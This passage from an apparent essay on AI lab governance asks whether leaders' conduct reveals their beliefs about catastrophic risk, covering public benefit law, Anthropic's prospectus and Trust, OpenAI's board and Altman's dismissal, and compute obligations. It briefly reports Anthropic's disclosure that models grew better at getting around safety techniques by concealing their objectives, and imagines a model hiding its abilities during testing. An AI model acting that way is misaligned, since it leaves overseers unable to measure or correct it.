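Anthropic and OpenAI's main operating company are both public benefit corporations, a type of for-profit company. Under sections 362 and 365 of the Delaware Code's chapter *Public Benefit Corporations*, the directors of such a company must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the company's charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives its public benefit as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity".

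The balancing duty makes caution easier to defend. A director of such a company who votes for a delay does not need to claim that it will eventually pay for itself, because the interests of outsiders count in their own right. But the statute does not specify how much weight directors must give each interest. A board could reject the delay because it believes humanity is best served by a careful company staying at the frontier. The wording of Anthropic's purpose does not rule out either choice.

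The statute also makes the balance very hard to enforce. Under section 365(b), directors satisfy their duties if their decision is informed and disinterested and a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve of it. Directors owe no duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. Section 365(c) adds that, unless the charter provides otherwise, a director without a conflict of interest who fails to strike the balance has not acted disloyally or in bad faith. This matters because Delaware lets companies excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty.

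Section 367 lets shareholders sue to enforce the balance only if they together own at least 2 percent of the shares or, if the company is listed on a national stock exchange, the lesser of 2 percent or $2 million worth. A large fund could easily meet that condition, but someone harmed by a model, or a charity worried about extinction, would have no standing without first buying shares. Investors who did sue would probably be more inclined to complain about lost profits than about too little caution, though the same lenient test would protect the directors from both complaints.

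Everyone else has to rely on what the company discloses. Section 366 requires the company to give stockholders a statement at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that Anthropic's disclosures on this subject describe its efforts but not the results.

### OpenAI's terms with two attorneys general

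OpenAI's directors work under a stricter rule. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and in October 2025 it turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", and California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in that state. Both attorneys general secured conditions before agreeing not to object to the change.

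The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists, among the commitments Delaware obtained, a rule that directors of the new corporation must consider only OpenAI's mission on safety and security issues and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the same rule and specifies that it is part of the corporation's charter. If investors' desire for revenue led a director to vote to release a model they thought unsafe, the director would be breaking this rule and could not cite fiduciary duty as a justification.

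The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can also require changes, and can halt a model's release even if the model falls within the company's own risk thresholds. The California Attorney General obtained a further promise of a contract that would give the committee "an effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair, initially Zico Kolter, may attend every meeting of the corporation's board but cannot be a member of it. Neither document expressly mentions stopping a training run, though both let the committee review the company's safety practices in model development.

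These terms are less restrictive than they seem. Neither document defines a safety or security issue, so much depends on who decides whether a launch raises one. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, including through its safe development, and a director could sincerely believe that reaching it before a less careful rival serves that mission. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted a critic, Robert Weissman, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Weissman may be right about how the directors will behave, but his complaint is about their willingness to use their freedom, and it does not support the claim that the law forces them to hurry.

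### How good an excuse duty is

In the example of the illustrative chief executive, fiduciary duty removes little of the evidence that conduct provides about beliefs. Suppose it forced the company to train on schedule one time in ten, which is probably an overestimate. A high-credence leader would then train with probability 0.37 and a low-credence leader with probability 0.955. An observer who saw the company train would lower the probability that the leader's credence is high from 50 to 28 percent, compared with 24 percent if the leader were unconstrained. Anyone who thinks conduct reveals much less than this needs to point to a different constraint, such as the company's dependence on investors or the risk that the directors will overrule the chief executive.

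### Acting on the company's judgement

A chief executive may also be legally required to carry out a board decision they disagree with, so the firm's conduct may not reflect their own beliefs. Laster explains in a footnote that officers are agents of the corporation as well as fiduciaries, and that agents owe a duty of obedience.

In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen distinguishes believing a claim from accepting it. Believing a claim means being disposed to feel that it is true when the question comes up. Accepting it means adopting a policy of using it as a premise when deciding what to do or think in a particular context, whether or not it feels true. People can decide what to accept but cannot simply decide what to believe. A defence lawyer may privately believe that a client is guilty and still accept the client's innocence for the trial, so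 a sensible juror would not take the closing speech as a report of the lawyer's opinion.

Suppose a company's safety staff estimate that a new model has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the board adopts that figure and approves the release. The chief executive thinks the true figure is nearer 10 percent, because the model might hide its abilities during testing. The chief executive argues for a delay and loses, then uses the board's figure when setting the launch date, reassuring customers and approving budgets. An observer who inferred the chief executive's beliefs from these actions would mistake the board's estimate for the chief executive's own. An observer could also overestimate the chief executive's concern if a frightened board ordered a delay and an unworried chief executive carried it out.

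The duty of obedience explains a single decision better than a whole career. A chief executive usually supplies much of the board's information and recommends what it should do, so the company's judgement often began as the chief executive's own. The duty also lasts only as long as the job. Someone who spends years acting on a premise they think is false, when human survival depends on whether it is true, could have resigned and needs a further reason for staying.

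### Catastrophe in Anthropic's prospectus

The law shapes what companies say as well as what they do. Before selling shares to the public in the United States, a company must publish a prospectus that describes the main risks to investors. The chief executive signs the registration statement that contains it. If the registration statement misstates or omits an important fact, investors who lose money can sue the company, its directors and the people who signed.

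The State of AI, an industry website, argues that the prospectus Anthropic published in October 2026 differs from the company's earlier warnings because it was issued under legal liability, whereas earlier talk of existential risk had done the company little harm and helped its brand. That liability is a reason to think that the company's lawyers considered the risk worth mentioning, but a much weaker reason to think that anyone considered it likely, since a company is safer listing even a remote danger than leaving it out.

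The incentive to list everything probably explains some of the document's length. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing and 50,400 in that of Quantinuum, a quantum computing company. Hardly anyone thinks quantum computers are an existential threat. Practice also varies between companies. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, found that SpaceX used 38 pages and Anthropic 93. Length is therefore a poor measure of how frightened anyone at Anthropic is.

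The content is more unusual. According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment might decline. It also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. In late September, The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026) described a draft that included the wording about existential risks, which remained in the public filing a month later.

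Some readers thought even this understated the danger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" to sound like a normal business. Chakravorti also objected that harms to the public appear in the document only as possible costs to Anthropic. In a passage that Ortutay quotes, for example, the company warned that its models might improve too fast for adequate safety measures, which "could adversely affect our business".

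Chakravorti's description is accurate, but the law largely accounts for it. A prospectus is addressed to people as investors in one company, and Laster held that directors owe them duties in that same narrow capacity. A leader would have had to describe a catastrophe as a threat to the share price whether or not they expected one. A company trying to sell shares would probably also adopt the muted tone that Mowshowitz noticed, whatever its chief executive believed. Neither that tone nor the word "existential" is therefore good evidence of how worried the chief executive privately was.

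Securities law may also affect what Amodei says elsewhere. Chakravorti notes that Anthropic told investors its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". That gives the company's lawyers a reason to tone down Amodei's essays and interviews. So if his warnings become milder after the share sale, that will be only weak evidence that he has become less worried.

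## Who can overrule or remove the chief executive

A chief executive's duty to carry out the board's decisions matters only if the board sometimes decides against the chief executive and can enforce its decision. Formal control is the power that share votes and company rules confer, such as the right to elect directors or dismiss an officer. Effective control is the power to prevail in a disagreement. Usually the same people hold both, because someone who expects to lose a vote seldom forces one. At OpenAI in November 2023, different people held them. The directors used their formal right to dismiss Sam Altman, but four days later he was returning as chief executive and most of them were leaving.

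### Formal control at five companies

The table shows who held formal control in December 2026. Two of the five developers belong to larger companies. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, Google's parent, and xAI, which makes Grok, is part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX.

| Company and leader | Who appoints the board | Who can dismiss the leader | How much the leader votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Dario Amodei) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven directors; the co-founders' special share decides the other three | A majority of the board | One of seven co-founders who jointly direct 50.1% of most stockholder votes |
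| OpenAI (Sam Altman) | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints and removes every director | The board, or the Foundation by replacing the board | One board seat and no controlling vote |
| Google DeepMind (Koray Kavukcuoglu) | Alphabet's stockholders elect Alphabet's board; Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold most of the votes | Google's management, with Alphabet's board above it | No controlling vote |
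| Meta (Mark Zuckerberg) | Stockholders, among whom Zuckerberg holds most of the votes | In practice, nobody without Zuckerberg's consent | A majority |
| xAI within SpaceX (Elon Musk) | SpaceX's stockholders, among whom Musk holds most of the votes | In practice, nobody without Musk's consent | A majority |

Zuckerberg and Musk can replace directors who vote against them, so neither can plausibly blame a board for a training run, though other constraints may still bind them. The head of Google DeepMind, whom The News International identified in November 2026 as Koray Kavukcuoglu, doesn't have the votes to overrule Alphabet. Neither does Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the lab and is better known for talking about AI risk. If Google's management wants a new model by a certain date, the lab's head can argue, comply or resign, so a launch on that date shows little about what the lab's head believes.

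### Anthropic's Trust

Anthropic divides control among more groups than the other four firms do, and part of the arrangement is only weeks old. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that its public share sale had closed. The company now has five classes of stock, three of which carry votes but no claim on profits.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, holds the single Class T share. According to the prospectus Anthropic filed in October, this share lets the Trust elect and remove a majority of the directors. Stokel-Walker (2026) puts the number at four of seven in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* Since the board can dismiss the chief executive, four directors elected by the Trust could remove Amodei even if every co-founder objected.

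The trustees might not use this power to slow the company down. The Trust has five seats, and *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the four people who held one in late October. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs a global health organisation. Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke once chaired the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body. If the Trust did remove Amodei, it might do so for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk.

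The Trust also has little say in ordinary decisions. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus expressly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. They influence the company mainly by choosing directors and giving advice. The board's role is also uncertain, as Kevin Frazier, a law scholar interviewed by Stokel-Walker, had seen no explicit requirement that management defer to the board on releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Those who could overrule Amodei may therefore never review much of the conduct from which outsiders infer his beliefs.

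An empty board seat can weaken the Trust further. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that the board had six members in early October. The Trust had elected three of the six, Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, but had not yet replaced a director who resigned in May. Holders of ordinary stock had elected Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. Investors with preferred stock, which carries special rights, had elected Yasmin Razavi.

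Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. If the board had split three to three over a launch date, Amodei would have won. He presumably could not have broken a tie over his own dismissal, but he would have kept his job because a tied motion fails. The Trust held a majority of the seats, but with one of its seats vacant, it could not outvote the other directors.

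That majority is also fairly recent. According to a comment under the LessWrong post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, the Trust elected only one of five directors in 2024, though the company expected that number to rise to three by the end of the year. Judging Amodei by an older decision therefore requires knowing who controlled the board at the time.

### The founders' share and the employees' shares

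Immediately before the listing, Anthropic issued one Class F share to a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders. The share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally, including the election of the three directors whom the Trust does not choose, and issuing more stock cannot dilute it. Preferred stockholders chose one of those three directors before the listing, but investors no longer have that seat.

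The prospectus warns buyers of the public Class A shares that they generally cannot affect any stockholder vote, "regardless of how they vote". Amazon and Google have even less say because their Class N stock ordinarily has no vote (Vonk, 2026, *Anthropic goes public*).

A majority of the co-founders must agree on how to vote the founders' share, so Amodei does not control it personally. While all seven co-founders remain, a majority is four, so Amodei and his sister need two more. According to Lichtenberg, if the co-founders cannot reach a majority, the share's votes follow those of the Class A holders, which would give the public real influence.

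The share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three co-founders at the company. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which makes it hard for outsiders to replace the directors quickly.

This protection is new for Amodei too. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in the summer of 2026 that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra voting power. Amodei did not have it when he approved every model that Anthropic released before November 2026.

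Employees other than the co-founders hold Class E shares, which carry votes on only a few matters. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) relayed a report that these shares would serve as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. Popular AI says the shares are for voting on specified protections. They matter here mainly for what they let staff do jointly with the co-founders.

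### The power to end the Trust

Until the listing, a supermajority of stockholders could end the Trust and remove the directors it had appointed. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, call this power a "kill switch". Anthropic called it a "failsafe" and did not publish the full details.

Outsiders tried to reconstruct the rule from the company's charter. *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, a post from the website AI Lab Watch, found that an earlier version required both a large stockholder vote and the consent of at least 75 percent of the board to change the provisions on the Trust. Directors elected by the Trust could therefore have blocked any such change once they made up most of the board. In a separate post, loops, who read the charter in October 2026, found nothing in it that let stockholders override the Trust without its consent. Both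 posts conclude that the investors' real power must come from the agreement that set up the Trust, which Anthropic had not published.

After reading the prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. That power seems to have passed from investors who mainly wanted a return to people who work at the company. This weakens one common excuse for Amodei, because investors can no longer threaten to abolish the Trust if its directors support a delay.

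Amodei is harder to remove than the Trust's four seats suggest, because trustees thinking of replacing him must consider whether his co-founders and staff would side with him. When OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to quit, and he returned as chief executive within days.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

In 2023, OpenAI was a nonprofit whose board controlled a for-profit subsidiary. Investors in the subsidiary, the largest of which was Microsoft, had no vote on the board. The directors chose their own successors. The board had six members, including Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The other four were the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley.

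On Friday 17 November, these four dismissed Altman, announcing that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned the same day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Over the weekend, executives and investors pressed for Altman's return. On Sunday night, the board instead replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch.

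Microsoft then offered to hire Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to accept unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed their letter and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. On Tuesday night the company announced an agreement for Altman to return. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo stayed on the new board.

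Sutskever gave some of the reasons for Altman's removal under oath in October 2025. He was testifying in a lawsuit that Musk, another of OpenAI's founders, had brought over its turn from charity towards business. Sutskever said that he had considered proposing the removal for at least a year, and that he had written the outside directors a 52-page memo, at their request, accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. He also recalled a meeting during the crisis at which executives warned that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and Toner answered that destroying it could be consistent with its mission.

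In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, Gioino (2026) reports that former directors testified at the 2026 trial of Musk's case that Altman had misled them. The jury ruled against Musk on 18 May, but his claims were about what OpenAI had promised as a charity, so the verdict does not settle whether Altman was honest with his board.

People still disagree about how far the dismissal was about safety. An independent review found that it resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concern about the safety of OpenAI's products. Fried and Reiter think safety was apparently at least part of the reason. Both may be partly right, because directors who cannot believe what the chief executive tells them cannot judge whether the company is being careful. Either way, the episode is weak evidence of how likely Altman thinks a catastrophe is, since a leader could mislead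 a board while being very worried or not worried at all.

The attempt to dismiss Altman in November 2023 is more relevant to premise 2, the claim that the chief executive could have acted otherwise. OpenAI's rules allowed the board to remove him with four votes, but the directors could not sustain his dismissal against opposition from Microsoft and nearly the whole staff. Altman had more freedom than the rules implied, so his conduct was better evidence of his own choices.

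But the staff and Microsoft were defending a chief executive who was expanding the business. The episode does not show that they would have defended one who wanted to halt it. If Altman had proposed a two-year pause and the directors had dismissed him for that, the letter might have attracted far fewer signatures, so he may have had much less freedom to stop than to continue.

### Who can overrule Altman now

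The 2025 reorganisation left the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in formal control of the business. A board would have clear authority to dismiss Altman again.

Fewer people seem inclined to try to overrule or remove Altman. In Gioino's article, Jesse Fried of Harvard Law School says that Altman selected the current board. Nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on the operating company's board. The exceptions are Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and observes meetings of the company's board without a vote. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar quoted by Stokel-Walker, worries that directors who serve on both boards will find it hard "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

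Altman also makes some of the relevant decisions himself. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, an internal group assesses each model and recommends safeguards. According to Stokel-Walker, the chief executive or someone designated in his place then makes the final decision on whether the model is safe enough to release. If the safety committee does not step in, a release is partly Altman's own act, and attributing it to "the board" would be misleading. Outsiders can reasonably infer that he thought the model acceptable to release, but not that he thinks advanced AI in general is safe.

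### Ben & Jerry's and guardians who do too much

Fried and Reiter use the term "self-appointed mission guardians" for people who can override investors for the sake of a company's mission and who answer only to themselves. They know of only three investor-backed companies that have given such people power despite a sharp conflict between mission and profit: Anthropic, OpenAI and the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

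When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that independent directors, who would choose their own successors, could override Unilever to protect the brand's "social mission" and integrity. Unilever kept control of finance and operations. The two sides settled their conflicts in private for about two decades.

In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's independent directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that the brand would not renew the licence of the company that made and sold its ice cream in Israel. Opponents of the decision organised boycotts, several American states sold their Unilever holdings, and lawsuits followed. According to Gioino, Unilever's market value dropped by between $20 billion and $26 billion over the following months, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. The directors did not get what they wanted either, because in 2022 Unilever gave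 the Israeli licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories Israel controls. In 2025 Unilever spun off its whole ice-cream business.

Fried and Reiter call this result "double trouble", because the guardians hurt investors and also achieved the opposite of what they intended. They explain that nothing in the arrangement stops guardians from going too far, because benefiting society is too open-ended a goal for a company to reward people for reaching it, and investors cannot replace guardians who misjudge. But others keep powers they can use to retaliate, such as Unilever's control over operations.

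The two scholars see the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors dismissed Altman, whom they did not trust, and nearly wiped out the investors' stakes. Altman then returned as chief executive, and most of the directors who had opposed him left the board. Several researchers with a reputation for caring about safety, including Sutskever and Murati, later left to found competing companies. Fried told Gioino that the directors' attempt to make OpenAI safer seemed to have made it less safe overall.

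This account of two cases is plausible, but it is far from establishing a general rule. The fall in Unilever's value may have had other causes, including its failed bid in early 2022 for GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business. Fried also discloses that he gave expert evidence in a private arbitration related to one of the conflicts the paper covers. The OpenAI example depends on what the company would have been like if the directors had done nothing, which nobody can know. If Altman was misleading them, leaving him in place would also have done harm. It is also unclear whether safety-minded researchers do less good at a company of their own.

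Fried and Reiter think Anthropic is much less exposed to this danger, because trustees who knew that investors could remove them would not push too hard. They published that argument in May 2026, before the founders' share existed. If the co-founders and employees now hold the investors' former power to remove trustees, the trustees still have reason to be careful, but the people who could remove them include the chief executive they are meant to oversee.

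### Guardians who do too little

Most critics have the opposite worry, that guardians will put profit first over time. Fried and Reiter call this the standard critique. On this view, guardians need investors to keep supplying money, depend on founders who are hard to replace, and face employees paid largely in shares, but have no comparable personal incentive to resist these pressures. The law scholar Roberto Tallarita argued after the OpenAI crisis that even inventive structures will struggle to restrain the profit motive. Ronit Levine Schnur and Moran Ofir call the influence of directors appointed to serve the public "largely symbolic".

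The *Powerless* post, the best-known version of this criticism as applied to Anthropic, argued that the company had not publicly shown that the Trust could do anything its stockholders disliked, since they could apparently overrule or abolish it on terms nobody outside had seen. The listing has since addressed much of this concern about investors, but a similar concern about insiders remains. The co-founders helped select the first trustees, and Frazier told Stokel-Walker that this might either preserve the company's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. According to KSL, Daniela Amodei sits on the board's nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors for that job, but it exempts Anthropic because the Trust controls most of the board.

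Both criticisms imply that a board will hardly ever succeed in overruling its chief executive, because directors may be too timid to try or may try and fail. A lack of open conflict is therefore hard to interpret. The directors may agree with the chief executive, they may have given up, or the chief executive may be dropping proposals that would provoke them.

The power to overrule or remove a chief executive can change a firm's decisions without a visible dispute, because the chief executive may drop a plan they expect to be blocked or punished for. Outsiders could not distinguish a chief executive who wanted to delay a model but said nothing after counting the likely votes from one who never wanted a delay.

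### A board that disagrees with itself

A board's decision can also be a poor guide to what its own members believe, even when they all vote honestly. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit study this problem in *Group Agency* (2011). In an AI version of their example, three directors agree that the company should delay a model only if the risk is high and a delay would help. They judge the two conditions differently:

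| | Is the risk high? | Would a delay help? | Should the company delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two of the three board members think the risk is high, and two think a delay would help, but only A votes to delay, so the company trains the model on schedule. An observer who concludes that the board members consider the risk low is wrong about two of them, including one who voted against the delay.

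Suppose one of these directors is the chief executive. The company's conduct is the same whichever one it is. If it is A, the chief executive wanted a delay and lost, so premise 2 is false. If it is B, the chief executive could have voted for a delay but thought it pointless, perhaps because a rival would take the lead. Premise 3 is then false, because a worried leader did not act differently. The argument "they keep building, so they do not believe it" reaches the right conclusion only if the chief executive is C.

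The outcome also depends on which question the board votes on. If the directors vote directly on the delay, they reject it by two to one. If they vote on each condition separately and let those results decide, the company delays even though two of the three directors oppose it.

List and Pettit proved in 2002 that a voting rule cannot always produce a complete and consistent set of group judgements if it must accept any consistent set of views from each member, count every member equally and treat every question in the same way. A board can avoid the difficulty by giving up one of these requirements. For example, it could give one person's judgement more weight, or treat the two conditions as more basic than the conclusion.

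A board in this position might announce that the risk is high, later agree that a delay would help, and then approve the training run, with a real majority behind it each time. Critics would call this hypocrisy, even though every director is honest and holds consistent views.

The chief executive often sets the board's agenda, which gives them considerable power over its decisions. In the example, a chief executive who wants to launch can ask the board to vote on the delay, and one who wants to wait can ask it to settle the two conditions first. Either can get the result they want without changing any director's mind. The chief executive's choice of question would be better evidence of what they wanted than the launch that followed, but outsiders can rarely see it because boards rarely publish their minutes.

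## Investors, cloud partners and computing contracts

Investors and suppliers can put pressure on a chief executive even if they have no votes. A frontier AI firm must pay for vast amounts of computing power before it knows what its models will earn, so it depends on those who can supply money or computers. Investors can promise money in instalments and attach conditions to the later ones. Cloud providers, which rent out computers in their data centres, can require the firm to pay even for capacity it doesn't use. Neither can order the firm to release a model, but these terms can make it expensive to delay a release.

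### Funding in instalments

Investors lose most of their influence once they have paid in full, so paying in instalments lets them keep some until the last payment. In March 2025 SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI. The total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure its for-profit arm by the end of the year. The condition did not make Altman act against his wishes, because he already wanted the restructuring, but it meant that a slow negotiation with the two attorneys general could be very costly.

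*Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) draws on the prospectus to describe staged investments in Anthropic by two of its suppliers, Google and Amazon. In March 2026 Google bought about $10 billion of non-voting stock and offered up to $20 billion more, which Anthropic can request until December 2030. Part of that money depends on revenue targets that Anthropic has so far exceeded. Amazon bought about $5 billion of stock and offered up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity.

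A pause that hurt sales could therefore delay Google's money just when Anthropic needed it. But these sums are now small compared with Anthropic's other funds. Its November share sale brought in $91.6 billion, and Anthropic announced that seven chip and cloud companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, had paid another $26 billion for non-voting Class N shares.

### A few large suppliers

Frontier AI firms get most of their computing from very few companies. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) puts signed contracts at about $300 billion each for Oracle and Microsoft, and $248 billion for Amazon. A firm that falls out with one of these suppliers cannot quickly find the same capacity elsewhere.

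Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic, facing a shortage of computing capacity, spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on computers rented at short notice, which cost much more than those it reserves for years. Together with a $2.0 billion accounting charge for donation matching, this spending turned a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million.

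Some suppliers are also competitors. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on capacity from SpaceX's AI business and expected the bill to reach about $3.1 billion a month in December 2026. Zinner reports that from early 2027 either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. Musk could then take a large amount of computing power away from a rival. The same clause would let Anthropic stop paying if it wanted to slow down.

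Suppliers also need these customers. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter to September 2026, about 11 percent of Microsoft's revenue. A supplier that punished a customer for pausing would hurt its own sales, so suppliers probably have more influence when a firm is negotiating for new capacity than under contracts already signed.

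### Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI

OpenAI has become less dependent on Microsoft but has committed to spend more on computing. Until October 2025, Microsoft had a right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing, so OpenAI had to offer it new business before going elsewhere. When OpenAI announced the end of that right, it also said it would buy a further $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. In February 2026, according to Index.vn, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to its existing $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud business.

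OpenAI also pays Microsoft a share of its revenue, which a source quoted by Quartz (2026) puts at 20 percent. Under the October 2025 terms, these payments would have ended once an expert panel verified that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that rivals or exceeds human intelligence. This gave OpenAI a financial reason to build AGI sooner, whatever its leaders thought of the danger. The companies removed that incentive in April 2026, when Microsoft (2026) announced that the payments would run through 2030 regardless of technical progress, up to a total cap.

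A company that pauses can bear a revenue share more easily than a fixed bill, because the payment falls with sales. If OpenAI lost $10 billion of sales, it would owe Microsoft $2 billion less, provided it had not reached the cap. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models through 2032, so it could keep selling existing models if Altman stopped releasing new ones. That weakens premise 3 a little, since a worried leader might see less point in a pause that left those models in use.

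### What the two firms owe

Anthropic's obligations are unusually well documented because it had to disclose them to investors. In October 2026, when the first version of the prospectus left the total blank, Mowshowitz put its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports a total of $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, from an amendment filed on 10 November. Of that total, $70.7 billion falls due in the year after 30 September 2026, and Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030.

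Anthropic's minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft are its hardest financial commitments to escape. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists them as $121.3 billion, $110.0 billion and $44.9 billion respectively, or about $34 billion a year in total if spread evenly over each contract. Anthropic owes the money even if it doesn't use the computing capacity. It can end a contract only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it, though it can also cancel any capacity that Microsoft never delivers.

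OpenAI has published no comparable filing. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that OpenAI's planned spending on computing rose by $256 billion between February and July 2026. The July presentation to investors projected that the company would spend $278 billion more than it took in. OpenAI is still raising money, and Deutscher (2026) covered its latest reported round in November, in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*.

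| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Signed computing contracts, on AIStockWire's count | $671.5 billion | $730.4 billion |
| Of which marked non-cancellable | $441.7 billion | None, but most have no disclosed cancellation terms |
| Company's own larger figure | $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations | $856 billion of planned computing |
| Cash and short-term investments | $131.9 billion in September 2026, before the share sale | Not public |
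| Recent finances | $567 million operating loss in the third quarter | Projected cash burn of $278 billion |

### What a six-month pause would cost

Suppose a company takes in $80 billion a year, pays a fixed $50 billion for computing and spends $20 billion on everything else. Half of its computers train new models and half serve customers. Its chief executive stops training for six months but keeps selling the existing models. Some customers switch to rivals' newer models, and revenue falls by a quarter.

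| Six months, in billions of dollars | No pause | Pause, fixed computing bill | Pause, no charge for idle training computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Computing | 25 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Other costs | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Profit or loss | +5 | −5 | +7.5 |

With a fixed bill, the pause turns a $5 billion profit into a $5 billion loss. If the company could stop paying for the idle training computers, it would make more money during the pause than before it. The loss may be smaller in practice, because the company could use the idle computers for safety research or perhaps rent them out, though the most likely renter would be a competitor.

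Growth makes the problem worse. Suppose the company had expected revenue to double to $160 billion the following year, and had signed contracts that raised its computing bill to $100 billion. With other costs of $40 billion, it would make a profit of $20 billion. If the pause held revenue to $120 billion, it would lose $20 billion.

A company with large enough reserves could pause despite such a loss. Anthropic had $131.9 billion before its November share sale, which raised about $117.6 billion before fees, so it has had nearly $250 billion to draw on. At the rate due over the coming year, six months of computing payments come to about $35 billion. Anthropic could pay that even if it sold nothing, so a six-month pause would be expensive but possible.

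Anthropic would find it much harder to stop growing for years. If its revenue stayed at the third-quarter level of $17 billion until the end of 2030, it would take in about $288 billion. Together with its reserves, that would cover the $451.6 billion of commitments and leave about $5 billion a quarter for everything else, slightly less than its other costs in the third quarter. Revenue could also fall. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that roughly 80 percent of it comes from business customers who pay by use, and that many contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

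The contracts therefore better explain why Amodei has not halted development for years than why he has not paused it for six months. Altman may have less room even for a short pause, because OpenAI expects to burn $278 billion and needs investors to stay confident. We cannot say how much less without knowing OpenAI's reserves or how easily it could cancel its contracts.

### The Gulf memo

Anthropic had less slack in the first half of 2025, when, Zinner reports, it spent about twice its revenue on computing. That July, Amodei told employees in a message obtained by WIRED that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar.

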